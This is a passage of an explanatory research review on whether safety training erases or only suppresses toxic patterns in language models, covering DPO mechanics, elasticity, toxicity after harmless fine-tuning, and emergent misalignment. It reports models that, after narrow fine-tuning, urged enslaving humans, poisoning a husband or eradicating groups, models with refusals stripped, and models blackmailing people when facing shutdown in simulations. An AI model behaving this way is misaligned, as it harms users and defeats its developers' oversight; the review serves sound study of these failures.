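The model can also do harm in two ways, by complying with harmful requests or by writing toxic text that nobody asked for. A chatbot that politely explains how to commit fraud does only the first. Most people who worry that a model is hateful beneath its politeness have unrequested toxicity in mind, but much of the research on lost safety training measures compliance. A finding that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests therefore doesn't show that it has become abusive.

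### What preference training changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared a model's internal workings before and after training it to be less toxic. They mainly studied a version of GPT-2 with about 355 million parameters. They first trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activity alone, and it was right 94% of the time. The classifier gave them a direction in that activity that represents toxicity.

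They then searched the weights for components that push the activity in that direction. One makes crude swear words more likely, and another does the same for words such as "delusional" and "hypocritical". To confirm that the components matter, the team subtracted one of them from the model's activity as it wrote. On 1,199 openings chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

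The team then safety-trained the model using direct preference optimisation. Each training pair contained an ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, marked as chosen, and a toxic continuation of the same sentence, marked as rejected. After about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score on the same 1,199 openings fell to 0.208.

Training had barely changed the weights, and the toxic components were still there. They were less active because many tiny changes elsewhere in the network kept its activity away from the states that trigger them. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model's most probable next word was a swear word. After training, the most probable word was "work", but the swear word still ranked third. This resembles the idealised formula, in which training makes a reply less probable without deleting it.

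Lee and colleagues also showed that they could undo the training. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, almost exactly where it had started. In the published version of the paper, they added Llama 2 7B, a model about 20 times as large, and reached the same conclusion.

This is good evidence that the ability to write abuse survives preference training. It is weaker evidence that the abuse will return, because the researchers knew which components to look for and reactivated them on purpose. We should also expect the ability to survive, because the penalty for drifting from the original model is meant to preserve what that model learned in pretraining. Lee and colleagues suspect that this penalty is why the changes were so small and widely spread.

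Later work revised this account, finding that quieter toxic components explain only part of the improvement. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the same GPT-2 model and three newer ones with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Preference training cut the toxicity scores of all four models by roughly half or more. The team then set only the most toxic components of each original model to their activity levels after training. If quieter toxic components were the whole explanation, this should have reproduced the full improvement, but it reproduced 24% in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in the other two.

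The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. Slightly more than half of its components moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, with a net effect of less toxicity. So Yang and colleagues agree that training leaves most of the original model in place, but they reject the idea that it works mainly by turning off a few toxic parts. Lee is an author of both papers.

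If the toxic tendency remains in the weights, developers might try to erase it with training designed for that purpose. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first used an existing method for making models forget dangerous knowledge, and it reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. A method that targeted toxicity in several layers at once reduced it by 6% to 24%.

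Toxicity is hard to delete partly because it has no single location in the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction that separates toxic from harmless text changes from layer to layer. For most pairs of layers, the similarity between the two directions is below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical. Atil and colleagues conclude that removing a tendency to be abusive is a different problem from removing a fact. Their modest results also suggest that developers cannot yet easily delete the toxic patterns that remain after preference training.

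### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards what they learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model that has to fit three sets of text: a large one that stands for the pretraining data, a much smaller one for the safety training, and a still smaller one for later fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning set grows, the model fits the other two less well, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the safety set, the model loses its fit to the safety data roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

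The theorem gives a plausible reason why safety training is fragile, but it relies on simplifying assumptions. It assumes the model trained on all three datasets together, while real training uses them in sequence, and networks often forget older material as they learn newer material. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation of their work. And a model that fits its safety data less well may be doing something new rather than returning to its old behaviour.

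Ji and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment, one of which tested what they call resistance. They fine-tuned three base models from Meta and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained later versions to imitate the replies of earlier ones, and vice versa. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets covering general instructions, truthfulness and safety. Some gaps were substantial, such as 0.227 against 0.323, but others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different replies as targets, so differences between the texts could explain part of the gap.

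The other experiment tested for rebound. The team trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on fewer negative ones. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started out the most positive, but they lost that positivity fastest and ended up more negative than the rest. Their decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained state. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe answers instead of reviews.

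The initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama models with more pretraining (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). If this pattern holds more widely, safety training could become easier to lose as models grow. But even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and three sizes are limited evidence of a trend.

The rebound experiment has a more basic problem as a test of whether old patterns return, because Ji and colleagues trained the models back using examples of the opposite behaviour. A model that writes negative reviews after training on negative reviews may be returning to patterns from its pretraining, or it may just be learning from the new examples. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to fine-tune a chatbot on harmless material and compare it with its own base model.

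### Harmless fine-tuning

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, come closest to this test. They fine-tuned six small chatbots from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They then gave the models 2,400 prompts: 1,000 random openings from *RealToxicityPrompts*, 1,000 of its most severely toxic ones, and 400 prompts about race, gender, age and religion. They ran a hate-speech classifier on the first 50 tokens of each reply.

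The table shows the share of replies that counted as toxic. Microsoft has not released base versions of its Phi models.

| Model | Base model | Developer's chatbot | Chatbot after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

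Safety training can wear away by accident. Toxicity rose in five of the six chatbots, although nobody had tried to make them more toxic. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B lost nearly all of the improvement their developers had achieved. Kini and colleagues likewise measured far more toxicity in models that developers had fine-tuned on worked reasoning.

It is less clear that the base models' own toxic patterns returned. Hawkins and colleagues set out two possible explanations. If the chatbots had lost the effects of their safety training, each one's toxicity rate should move towards that of its own base model. If they were learning a new style from Dolly, their rates should all become similar, whatever their base models.

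The figures fit the second explanation somewhat better. The six chatbots' rates of toxic output ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the extra training and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards. Among the four with a known base model, Gemma 2B had the least toxic base but ended up the most toxic, well above its base model's rate. Llama 2 7B had the most toxic base and ended up the least toxic. Four models are too few to settle the question, and Hawkins and colleagues leave it open. Training the base models on Dolly as well would have shown what rate that dataset produces in a model with no safety training to forget.

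A third possibility is that training on Dolly changed how the chatbots treat an unfinished sentence. A developer's chatbot may respond to an offensive fragment by commenting on it or declining to continue. After training on Dolly's 15,000 plain answers, it may just finish the sentence. The results for Gemma 2B are compatible with this. Its rate of toxic output rose from 1.5% to 14.6% on the severely toxic openings, but only from 0.5% to 3.7% on the random ones.

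Hawkins and colleagues also tested 12 versions of the same chatbots that other people had fine-tuned and shared online. Eight were more toxic than the original chatbot and four were very slightly less toxic. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.3 percentage points to a rise of 6.5, and the purpose of the fine-tuning did not reliably predict the result. A version of Gemma 2B for customer support went from 1.1% to 2.4%, while a German version of Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 4%. If all further training pulled models back towards their pretraining, we would expect toxicity to rise more consistently. None of the 12 came with published safety tests, so people who downloaded them could not look up whether toxicity had changed.

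### Base models and models without refusals

Even a complete return to the base model would produce less toxic output than people tend to imagine. The four base models in the study gave toxic replies to the random openings between 1.3% and 2.2% of the time. Those openings were nastier than ordinary text, but the classifier checked only for abuse aimed at groups, so it would have missed much ordinary rudeness.

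The same base models gave toxic replies to the severely toxic openings between 8.7% and 15.2% of the time. So a chatbot that lost all its safety training would probably remain civil in most conversations and become much worse in hostile ones. The stress test in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* showed that models with safety training can also behave badly in hostile settings.

We know less about models trained only to be helpful. Jain and colleagues found a clear drop in toxicity after training on instructions, which suggests that learning to behave like an assistant removes much of the abuse without any special effort to prevent it. But instruction datasets often include some refusals, so these were not purely helpful models. The Dolly results also show that helpful examples do not always keep toxicity low.

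The most direct evidence that a model can lose its refusals without becoming much more toxic comes from a version of Gemma 2 2B with its refusals removed. It gave toxic replies to 0.8% of the 2,400 prompts, compared with 0.6% for the developer's chatbot and 6.6% for the base model. On the severely toxic openings, its rate was 1.2%, compared with 1.1% for the developer's chatbot.

An "uncensored" version of Llama 2 7B behaved differently, with a rate of 10.0%, compared with 6.3% for the developer's chatbot and 9.2% for the base model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the people who made the two models may have used different data, but the documentation was not detailed enough for them to check. They also didn't test whether either model now complied with harmful requests. With one example of each outcome, both in small models, we can say that a model can lose its refusals and stay polite,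 but not how often this happens.

The persona account offers a possible explanation. If post-training teaches a model to play a polite assistant who also refuses certain requests, someone could remove the refusals and leave the rest of the character intact. Atil and colleagues cite research consistent with this idea, which found that post-training substantially changed how models represent refusal internally but largely preserved their representations of facts and truthfulness. Refusal therefore seems to be more of a late addition than much of a chatbot's other behavior.

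### Swearing in working notes

In November 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, noticed some of them swearing without being asked to. Many current models write long working notes before and between their actions, and users rarely see these notes. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes 2,655 attempts by Thinking Machines' model of that name at tasks such as programming and scientific analysis. The model used one swear word in 50 of them, nearly always in long attempts that were going badly. As it gave up on one task, it swore and wrote "IT'S NOT WORKING. NOTHING WORKS."

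Five days later, Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) extended the search to 102 models and about 200,000 attempts. Fourteen models swore, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro did so most often, in 8.2% of its attempts, usually by writing "wtf".

The swearing in private notes does not seem to be simply left over from pretraining. All 14 models that swore came out on or after July 16, 2026, while the 44 older models in the search never swore in about 61,000 attempts. The older models had also learned from huge amounts of human text, so if pretraining were the whole explanation, some of them should have sworn too. Still, the words must ultimately come from human writing, and developers probably pay less attention to manners in private notes than in replies.

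Something about recent training seems to matter more. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) reports that Vals AI attributes the swearing to newer models training on longer tasks, which are also the tasks on which they tend to swear. Fireworks made Ember-1 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3 to reach its answers with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens. Ember-1 swore in 1.8% of its attempts and Kimi K3 in 0.5%, so the further training may have increased the swearing. But Vals did not have equal numbers of attempts from the two models, and the difference could partly reflect the tasks.

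These reports are at most weak evidence about toxicity, because nobody had removed the models' safety training and the models were mostly cursing their own mistakes rather than insulting anyone. A classifier that relies on rude words would flag many of these notes as toxic, but they have little in common with what Grok posted.

### How far safety training carries over

Old patterns can also appear while the safety training is still in place, in situations it never covered. How often this happens depends on how far the training generalizes beyond its examples. Anthropic published two rather different assessments of this in 2026.

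*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models in which some training carried over widely. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it into fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is quite a different task from resisting temptation. It also helped to train models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

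In December, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. In the May experiments, training on examples that resembled the test clearly failed to carry over. The experiments show that training can have wide effects with the right material, whereas Lindsey was describing what often happens in practice. The December remark is probably the better guide to a typical chatbot, because it is more recent and reflects more than one set of experiments. The May results are better evidence of what developers could achieve, but they concern an AI's conduct in dilemmas, and toxic language may not respond in the same way.

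Jain and colleagues measured high toxicity in Hindi, where safety training was probably missing. This is still the best evidence that safety training against toxic language carries over poorly between languages. A chatbot whose safety training is intact may therefore behave much like its base model when a user writes in Hindi.

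## Is emergent misalignment the return of old patterns or something new?

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a polite chatbot praised the Nazis after they fine-tuned it on flawed computer code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where a model becomes harmful in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A model is misaligned when its behaviour goes against the values its developers intended. Because the code contained nothing about Nazis, many people concluded that the hatred had been in the model all along and that the fine-tuning had stripped away the safety training on top of it.

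### The insecure-code experiment

Betley works at Truthful AI, a nonprofit that studies, among other things, how well language models can describe themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* describes how the team found the effect by accident. They collected 6,000 requests for code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw, and fine-tuned several models on them, including GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time. The examples did not label the code as unsafe.

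The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. It rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40, which made the team curious about its other behaviour. It refused to give a recipe for napalm. But in reply to harmless questions, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

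The altered model gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect less often, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the team asked for code.

The team also trained comparison models on other data. Training on secure code did not cause the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure replies when the user had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. "Jailbroken" models, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests, gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the models trained on insecure code.

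### The mask reading

Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio, an AI company, repeated the experiment and described it in a Wall Street Journal op-ed of June 27, 2025, reproduced in MindBlog's *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025). They spent $10 and 20 minutes fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few examples of insecure code, then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about the future it would like for various groups of people. The original model's answers were all kind. The fine-tuned model's answers sometimes favored the eradication of Jews or of white people, and they were extremely hostile to Jews nearly five times as often as they were negative about Black people. Other answers were helpful or were refusals.

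Berg and Rosenblatt compared the underlying model to a Shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. In their view, pretraining on everything from Shakespeare to terrorist manifestos creates the monster, post-training paints a friendly face on it, and their experiment showed "how easily that face paint comes off". Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *For $10, You Can Crack ChatGPT Into a Horrifying Monster*, likewise called it alarmingly easy to "revert" a working model to a Shoggoth.

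The mask reading is attractive because it offers a source for the antisemitism, which can't have come from the flawed code. But the experiment also added something to the model, even if it took something away. The new examples showed an assistant giving people code that would expose them to hackers, without warning them, so the model may have learned to be an assistant that harms people. We can call this the bad-examples reading.

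The comparison models already rule out the simplest version of the mask reading, in which any further training removes a model's safety training. If that were true, training on secure code would also have produced a hateful model, and it didn't. The jailbroken models lost their refusals without becoming nearly as malicious as the models trained on insecure code, much like the version of Gemma 2 2B that stopped refusing and stayed polite. A more careful version is still possible, in which bad examples are especially good at undoing safety training, and it would lead to different predictions from the bad-examples reading.

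| Question | Mask reading | Bad-examples reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the altered model behave like its base model? | Yes | Not especially |
| What do bad examples do to a model without safety training? | Little, since it has no mask to lose | They make it malicious |
| Does the altered model refuse fewer harmful requests? | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Which questions get the worst answers? | Those on which the base model is worst | Those most like the bad examples |

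### Comparisons with the base model

Giordani (2025) makes the main research case for the mask reading in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, which compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba: the base model, the chatbot, and the chatbot after training on insecure code. One test used a harmful answer from Betley's experiment, in which a model wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. The chatbot gave these words a low probability, while the base model and the altered chatbot gave them much higher probabilities that were very similar to each other. After "I wish I could", the chatbot strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their probability across many words, including "control" and "erase".

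Giordani then measured how far the chatbot's internal activity differed from the base model's when both processed insecure code, and checked where the altered chatbot fell along the line between the two. Its activity was close to the original chatbot's in the early layers but drifted towards the base model's in the deeper layers.

These results fit the mask reading but do not establish it. Measuring how far the altered model has moved along a line from the base model to the chatbot would miss anything new it had learned in another direction. Two models can also give a harmful sentence similar probabilities for different reasons. A base model spreads its probability widely because the text could come from many kinds of speaker, while the altered chatbot may favour the sentence because it has learned to play somebody nasty. Giordani also found that the insecure code and the "educational" version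 pulled the chatbot's weights in different and sometimes opposite directions, although the replies were identical. That is hard to explain unless the new examples played an important role, and Giordani accepts that they teach the model something about intent.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of bad advice and insecure code. They compared the fine-tuned models with pretrained ones question by question, using other AI models to score the answers for harmlessness. If fine-tuning had returned the models to their pretrained state, both groups should have had similar overall scores and given their worst answers to the same questions.

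The altered models' scores only weakly resembled the pretrained model's. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, all seven altered models tested had scores that differed significantly from the pretrained model's. The average correlation with the pretrained model's scores was 0.30, both on these questions and on 1,414 ordinary user questions, so the pretrained model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in an altered model's scores. Even this may overstate how much the altered models inherited, because some questions give any model more opportunity to say something harmful.

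Forgetting does seem to play some part. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Researchers at OpenAI found that GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless text written by people. This is roughly what we would expect from elasticity, the proposed tendency of models to slip back towards their pretraining. But when the OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on correct answers it had written itself, no misalignment appeared. Human writing may disrupt a chatbot more because it differs more from the chatbot's own style.

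The evidence on refusals counts more clearly against the mask reading. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then measured eight kinds of harmful behaviour on subjects outside the training data. They scored each behaviour's rise as a share of the most it could have risen, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the models' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero. Refusal rates barely moved, with changes ranging from a fall of 6.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.8.

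Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, likewise saw no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests after training a Qwen model on risky financial advice. They concluded that emergent misalignment mostly means harmful answers to harmless questions. We would expect the opposite if the main change were the loss of safety training. Their conclusion fits the first altered GPT-4o, which refused to explain napalm but recommended antifreeze.

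Domingues and colleagues separately scored abusive and toxic content, the behaviour closest to what Grok posted. The score rose by 64% of the possible increase in Ministral 3 14B and 31% in Llama 3.3 70B, but by less than 5% in the two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen3.8 result may be misleading because the fine-tuning method could not modify some parts of the model's unusual design. Ministral lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its harmful answers may be due to reduced ability.

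### Models that never had safety training

OpenAI ran the most direct test of the mask reading in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The team used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request. The model's post-training data contained no refusals, so it had little safety training to lose.

To create the new examples, the researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and personal finance, and then answer them correctly, with obvious errors, or with subtle errors. They fine-tuned a separate model on each set and asked each model 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

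Before it was trained on wrong answers, the helpful-only model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Afterward it was broadly malicious, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o was after the same training. Training on correct answers did not have this effect on either version. So bad examples can produce emergent misalignment in a model that has no safety training to remove. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues mention that Betley's group also saw signs of the effect in a pretrained model, which would mean that it doesn't depend on the other stages of post-training either.

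Safety training mattered more when Wang and colleagues used rewards instead of written examples. They rewarded two versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. Both the safety-trained and helpful-only versions became misaligned, but the helpful-only version became substantially more so. Wang and colleagues think this may be because a model that already produces more harmful replies gives the rewards more to reinforce.

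A reward is a number and contains no information about what a villain would say, so the models must already have learned something about how villains talk. Some models' written reasoning contained references to a "bad boy persona" or to AntiGPT, a character users ask for when they want to get around a chatbot's rules.

### The toxic persona feature

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used pretraining text to train a second network that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They then looked for features that were more active after the bad training. They added each of the 1,000 features that had increased most to the original model's activity to see whether it caused misaligned answers. They also subtracted the most promising ones from the altered models' activity to see whether the answers improved.

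Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the strongest responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the team called it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the altered models suppressed much of their misalignment. The increase in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the team's main comparison. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

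They explain emergent misalignment through the characters that a model learns in pretraining, much as Marks and colleagues later did. A character who gives bad advice makes the bad examples more probable, so strengthening that character lowers the loss during fine-tuning. But the character also has other habits, which appear when somebody asks about other subjects, such as boredom or marriage.

The team also reversed the effect by taking the GPT-4o trained on insecure code and training it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only one ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. Results on a wider set of tests also improved, although some behaviours did not return fully to normal.

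Such a quick recovery counts against the mask reading. Secure code teaches nothing about murder or racism, so it is hard to see how so few examples could rebuild safety training that had been lost. More likely, the training was still in the weights and the model had switched to a character that didn't use it.

The recovery may be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% on the usual questions, but some returned when the prompt resembled the original coding data. Rao and colleagues' Qwen model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. OpenAI used a different model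 and different data, so Rao's finding doesn't overturn its result, but similar checks there would be useful.

### Tracing harmful features to documents

If a toxic character comes from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the kind of text the model learned it from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, the models gave misaligned replies 17% to 35% of the time. Training on good answers from the same subjects left the rate below 0.5%.

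They found features much like OpenAI's. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature responds to attempts to turn a chatbot into an "evil" or uncensored version of itself. Adding it to a well-behaved model made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. Adding randomly chosen features had almost no such effect. The fine-tuning had also weakened features for refusals, safety warnings and the assistant's identity. When they strengthened a feature for the assistant's role in a misaligned Llama model, misaligned answers fell from 23% to under 2%.

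The developers had not published the models' pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used one million web documents from Olmo 3's training data as a stand-in. They ranked the documents by how strongly they activated the harmful features. Those near the top included stories and fan pages about villains, texts about domination and abuse, and writing about getting round restrictions. Sarcasm features instead responded to a mocking tone across many subjects. Much of this material was not hate speech, and a filter that removed only abusive language would miss it.

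The team then tested whether such documents could cause misalignment. For three features, they selected 1,000 highly ranked documents, wrote a question for each, and fine-tuned models on the pairs, changing the human text only to remove web clutter. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. The team also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and fewer than 10% were incoherent. With the same training settings, new questions and answers based on random documents produced a misalignment rate of 4.0%.

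The subject matter therefore contributed, but only when the text had the right form. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the answer form or the machine phrasing mattered. The chemistry experiment suggests that the form mattered at least partly, since people wrote those answers and they still caused misalignment. A forum reply reads more like an answer than a blog post does, even when a suitable question precedes the post. The chemistry result also conflicts with the statement by Vetter and colleagues that, to their knowledge, nobody had produced the effect by fine-tuning on human data.

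The rankings also don't prove where the features came from. A document can activate a villain feature even if the model learned nothing from it, and it may not have been in the model's training data. To prove that such documents produced the features, researchers would have to pretrain models with and without them.

### The similarity account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think talk of evil personas makes the effect sound stranger than it is. They argue that models simply generalise from the bad examples to similar prompts, and that we can predict before training which prompts it will affect.

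Researchers gathered 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They measured how much a model's internal activity on each prompt differed from its average activity on the prompts in a bad dataset. They then fine-tuned the model on that dataset and had GPT-5.4 score how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between this difference and the evil score averaged −0.73, so prompts more like the training examples tended to draw more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

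The correlation is high partly because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the network layer with the strongest correlation. Individual answers are harder to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could explain between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions from the models' activity before fine-tuning, which is weaker support for the same general idea.

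The form of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content as close as they could. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. The similarity account predicts this, because most test questions ask for advice or opinions.

Li and colleagues' findings conflict with an influential claim by Anna Soligo and colleagues. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo's team found that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converge on a shared representation of general misalignment. They argued that training finds this broad solution because it is more stable and gives a lower loss than misbehaving on only one task. Li and colleagues agree that the directions representing misalignment are similar when the datasets are similar. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for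 bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, or effectively none.

They then removed these directions from the model trained on bad medical advice. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3% when they removed its own direction, but rose to 15.3% when they removed the direction from insecure code. This is strong evidence that no single direction controls misalignment in every model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cautions that even when directions match, the same components need not be responsible.

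This result does not rule out OpenAI's toxic persona feature. Wang and colleagues found the feature both in GPT-4o models trained on code and in those trained on advice, though the code model had the most unusual mixture of features. Two models could share one feature and still differ greatly in their overall direction. Vetter and colleagues found similar features across their datasets, but none of those datasets consisted of code completions like Betley's. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet compare them fairly.

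Li and colleagues' case against personas is weaker. They told four models to act evil and found an average correlation with distance of only −0.08, compared with −0.75 in models fine-tuned on insecure code. They reason that an evil character would be evil everywhere, which the fine-tuned models were not. But the values behind the −0.08 average ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and Olmo's correlation was nearly the same whether it was told to be evil (−0.66) or fine-tuned (−0.65). A model may also learn to play a character only in certain settings, much as Grok did in hostile threads.

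The similarity account mostly explains where the bad behaviour spreads, but it also doesn't explain what the answers contain. It can predict that a question about quick money will get a worse answer than a request for a translation, but not that the answer will suggest robbing a bank. Insecure code doesn't mention bank robbery, so the model must get the idea from elsewhere. The characters it has learned help explain what form the bad behaviour takes.

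### Training a model to state what it thinks is false

Fine-tuning on wrong answers can cause emergent misalignment even when the answers are harmless. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. After training on slightly wrong mathematics answers, the model gave misaligned replies to 4% of unrelated questions. With nonsensical answers, the rate rose above 60%, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the effect was larger when the original model gave the wrong answers less credence.

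A second experiment tested whether it matters if the model believes the falsehood it is trained to state. The team chose 12 recent facts that the model already knew and trained it to assert the opposite. One version of the training data came from telling a model to state the false claim and never admit that it was false. Another described a coherent world in which the claim was true. The coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Judging by measurements of their internal activity, models were usually more misaligned when they still represented the true fact as true.

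If so, training on the same sentence can be harmless for one model and harmful for another, depending on what each has already learned. This fits the idea of characters reasonably well, since someone who keeps saying things they know to be false is a liar, and pretraining data contains many examples of liars. But persona measurements of the training data did not predict which of the two versions would cause more misalignment, so existing persona tools miss something important.

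### Malign agency or learned human behaviour?

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, discuss related cases in which models threatened, deceived or blackmailed people in simulated workplaces. They argue that models learn how people deal with one another from laws, contracts, negotiations and quarrels, and they reject the Shoggoth picture of a creature with its own hostile purposes. On their account, models are usually helpful because most of these dealings are cooperative, but the record also shows what people do when they hold power over somebody and have few other options. They place blackmail at the far end of a scale that includes ultimatums and take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

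Sornette and colleagues agree with Berg and Rosenblatt that post-training leaves harmful patterns in place, but disagree about what those patterns are. Sornette and colleagues argue that cooperative patterns come from pretraining just as much as coercive ones do, and that training on human preferences changes how readily a model uses each. The model's friendly behavior would then be no more artificial than its harmful behavior, as Shanahan and colleagues also hold.

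This argument is conceptual, with no experiments of its own, and it fits blackmail better than emergent misalignment. A model facing shutdown in a simulated office is in the sort of conflict where people make threats. A user who says they are bored poses no threat and offers nothing to bargain over, so the fine-tuning, and not just the situation, must help explain why a model recommends electrocution.

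### What each stage of training contributes

The content of the malicious answers comes almost entirely from pretraining. Neither flawed code nor a numerical reward could teach a model to call for burning Jewish businesses. Pretraining probably also explains why different kinds of bad behaviour appear together, because in the stories and arguments that models learn from, people who give dangerous advice in earnest tend to behave badly in other ways. The evidence for specific sources, such as villains on fan pages, is suggestive but indirect.

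The fine-tuning examples determine whether this content comes out, and largely where. Models with the same pretraining and safety training became malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code but stayed polite after fine-tuning on secure code. The share of bad examples also matters. Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared when about a quarter of the health examples were wrong, but only when about three quarters of the code examples were insecure.

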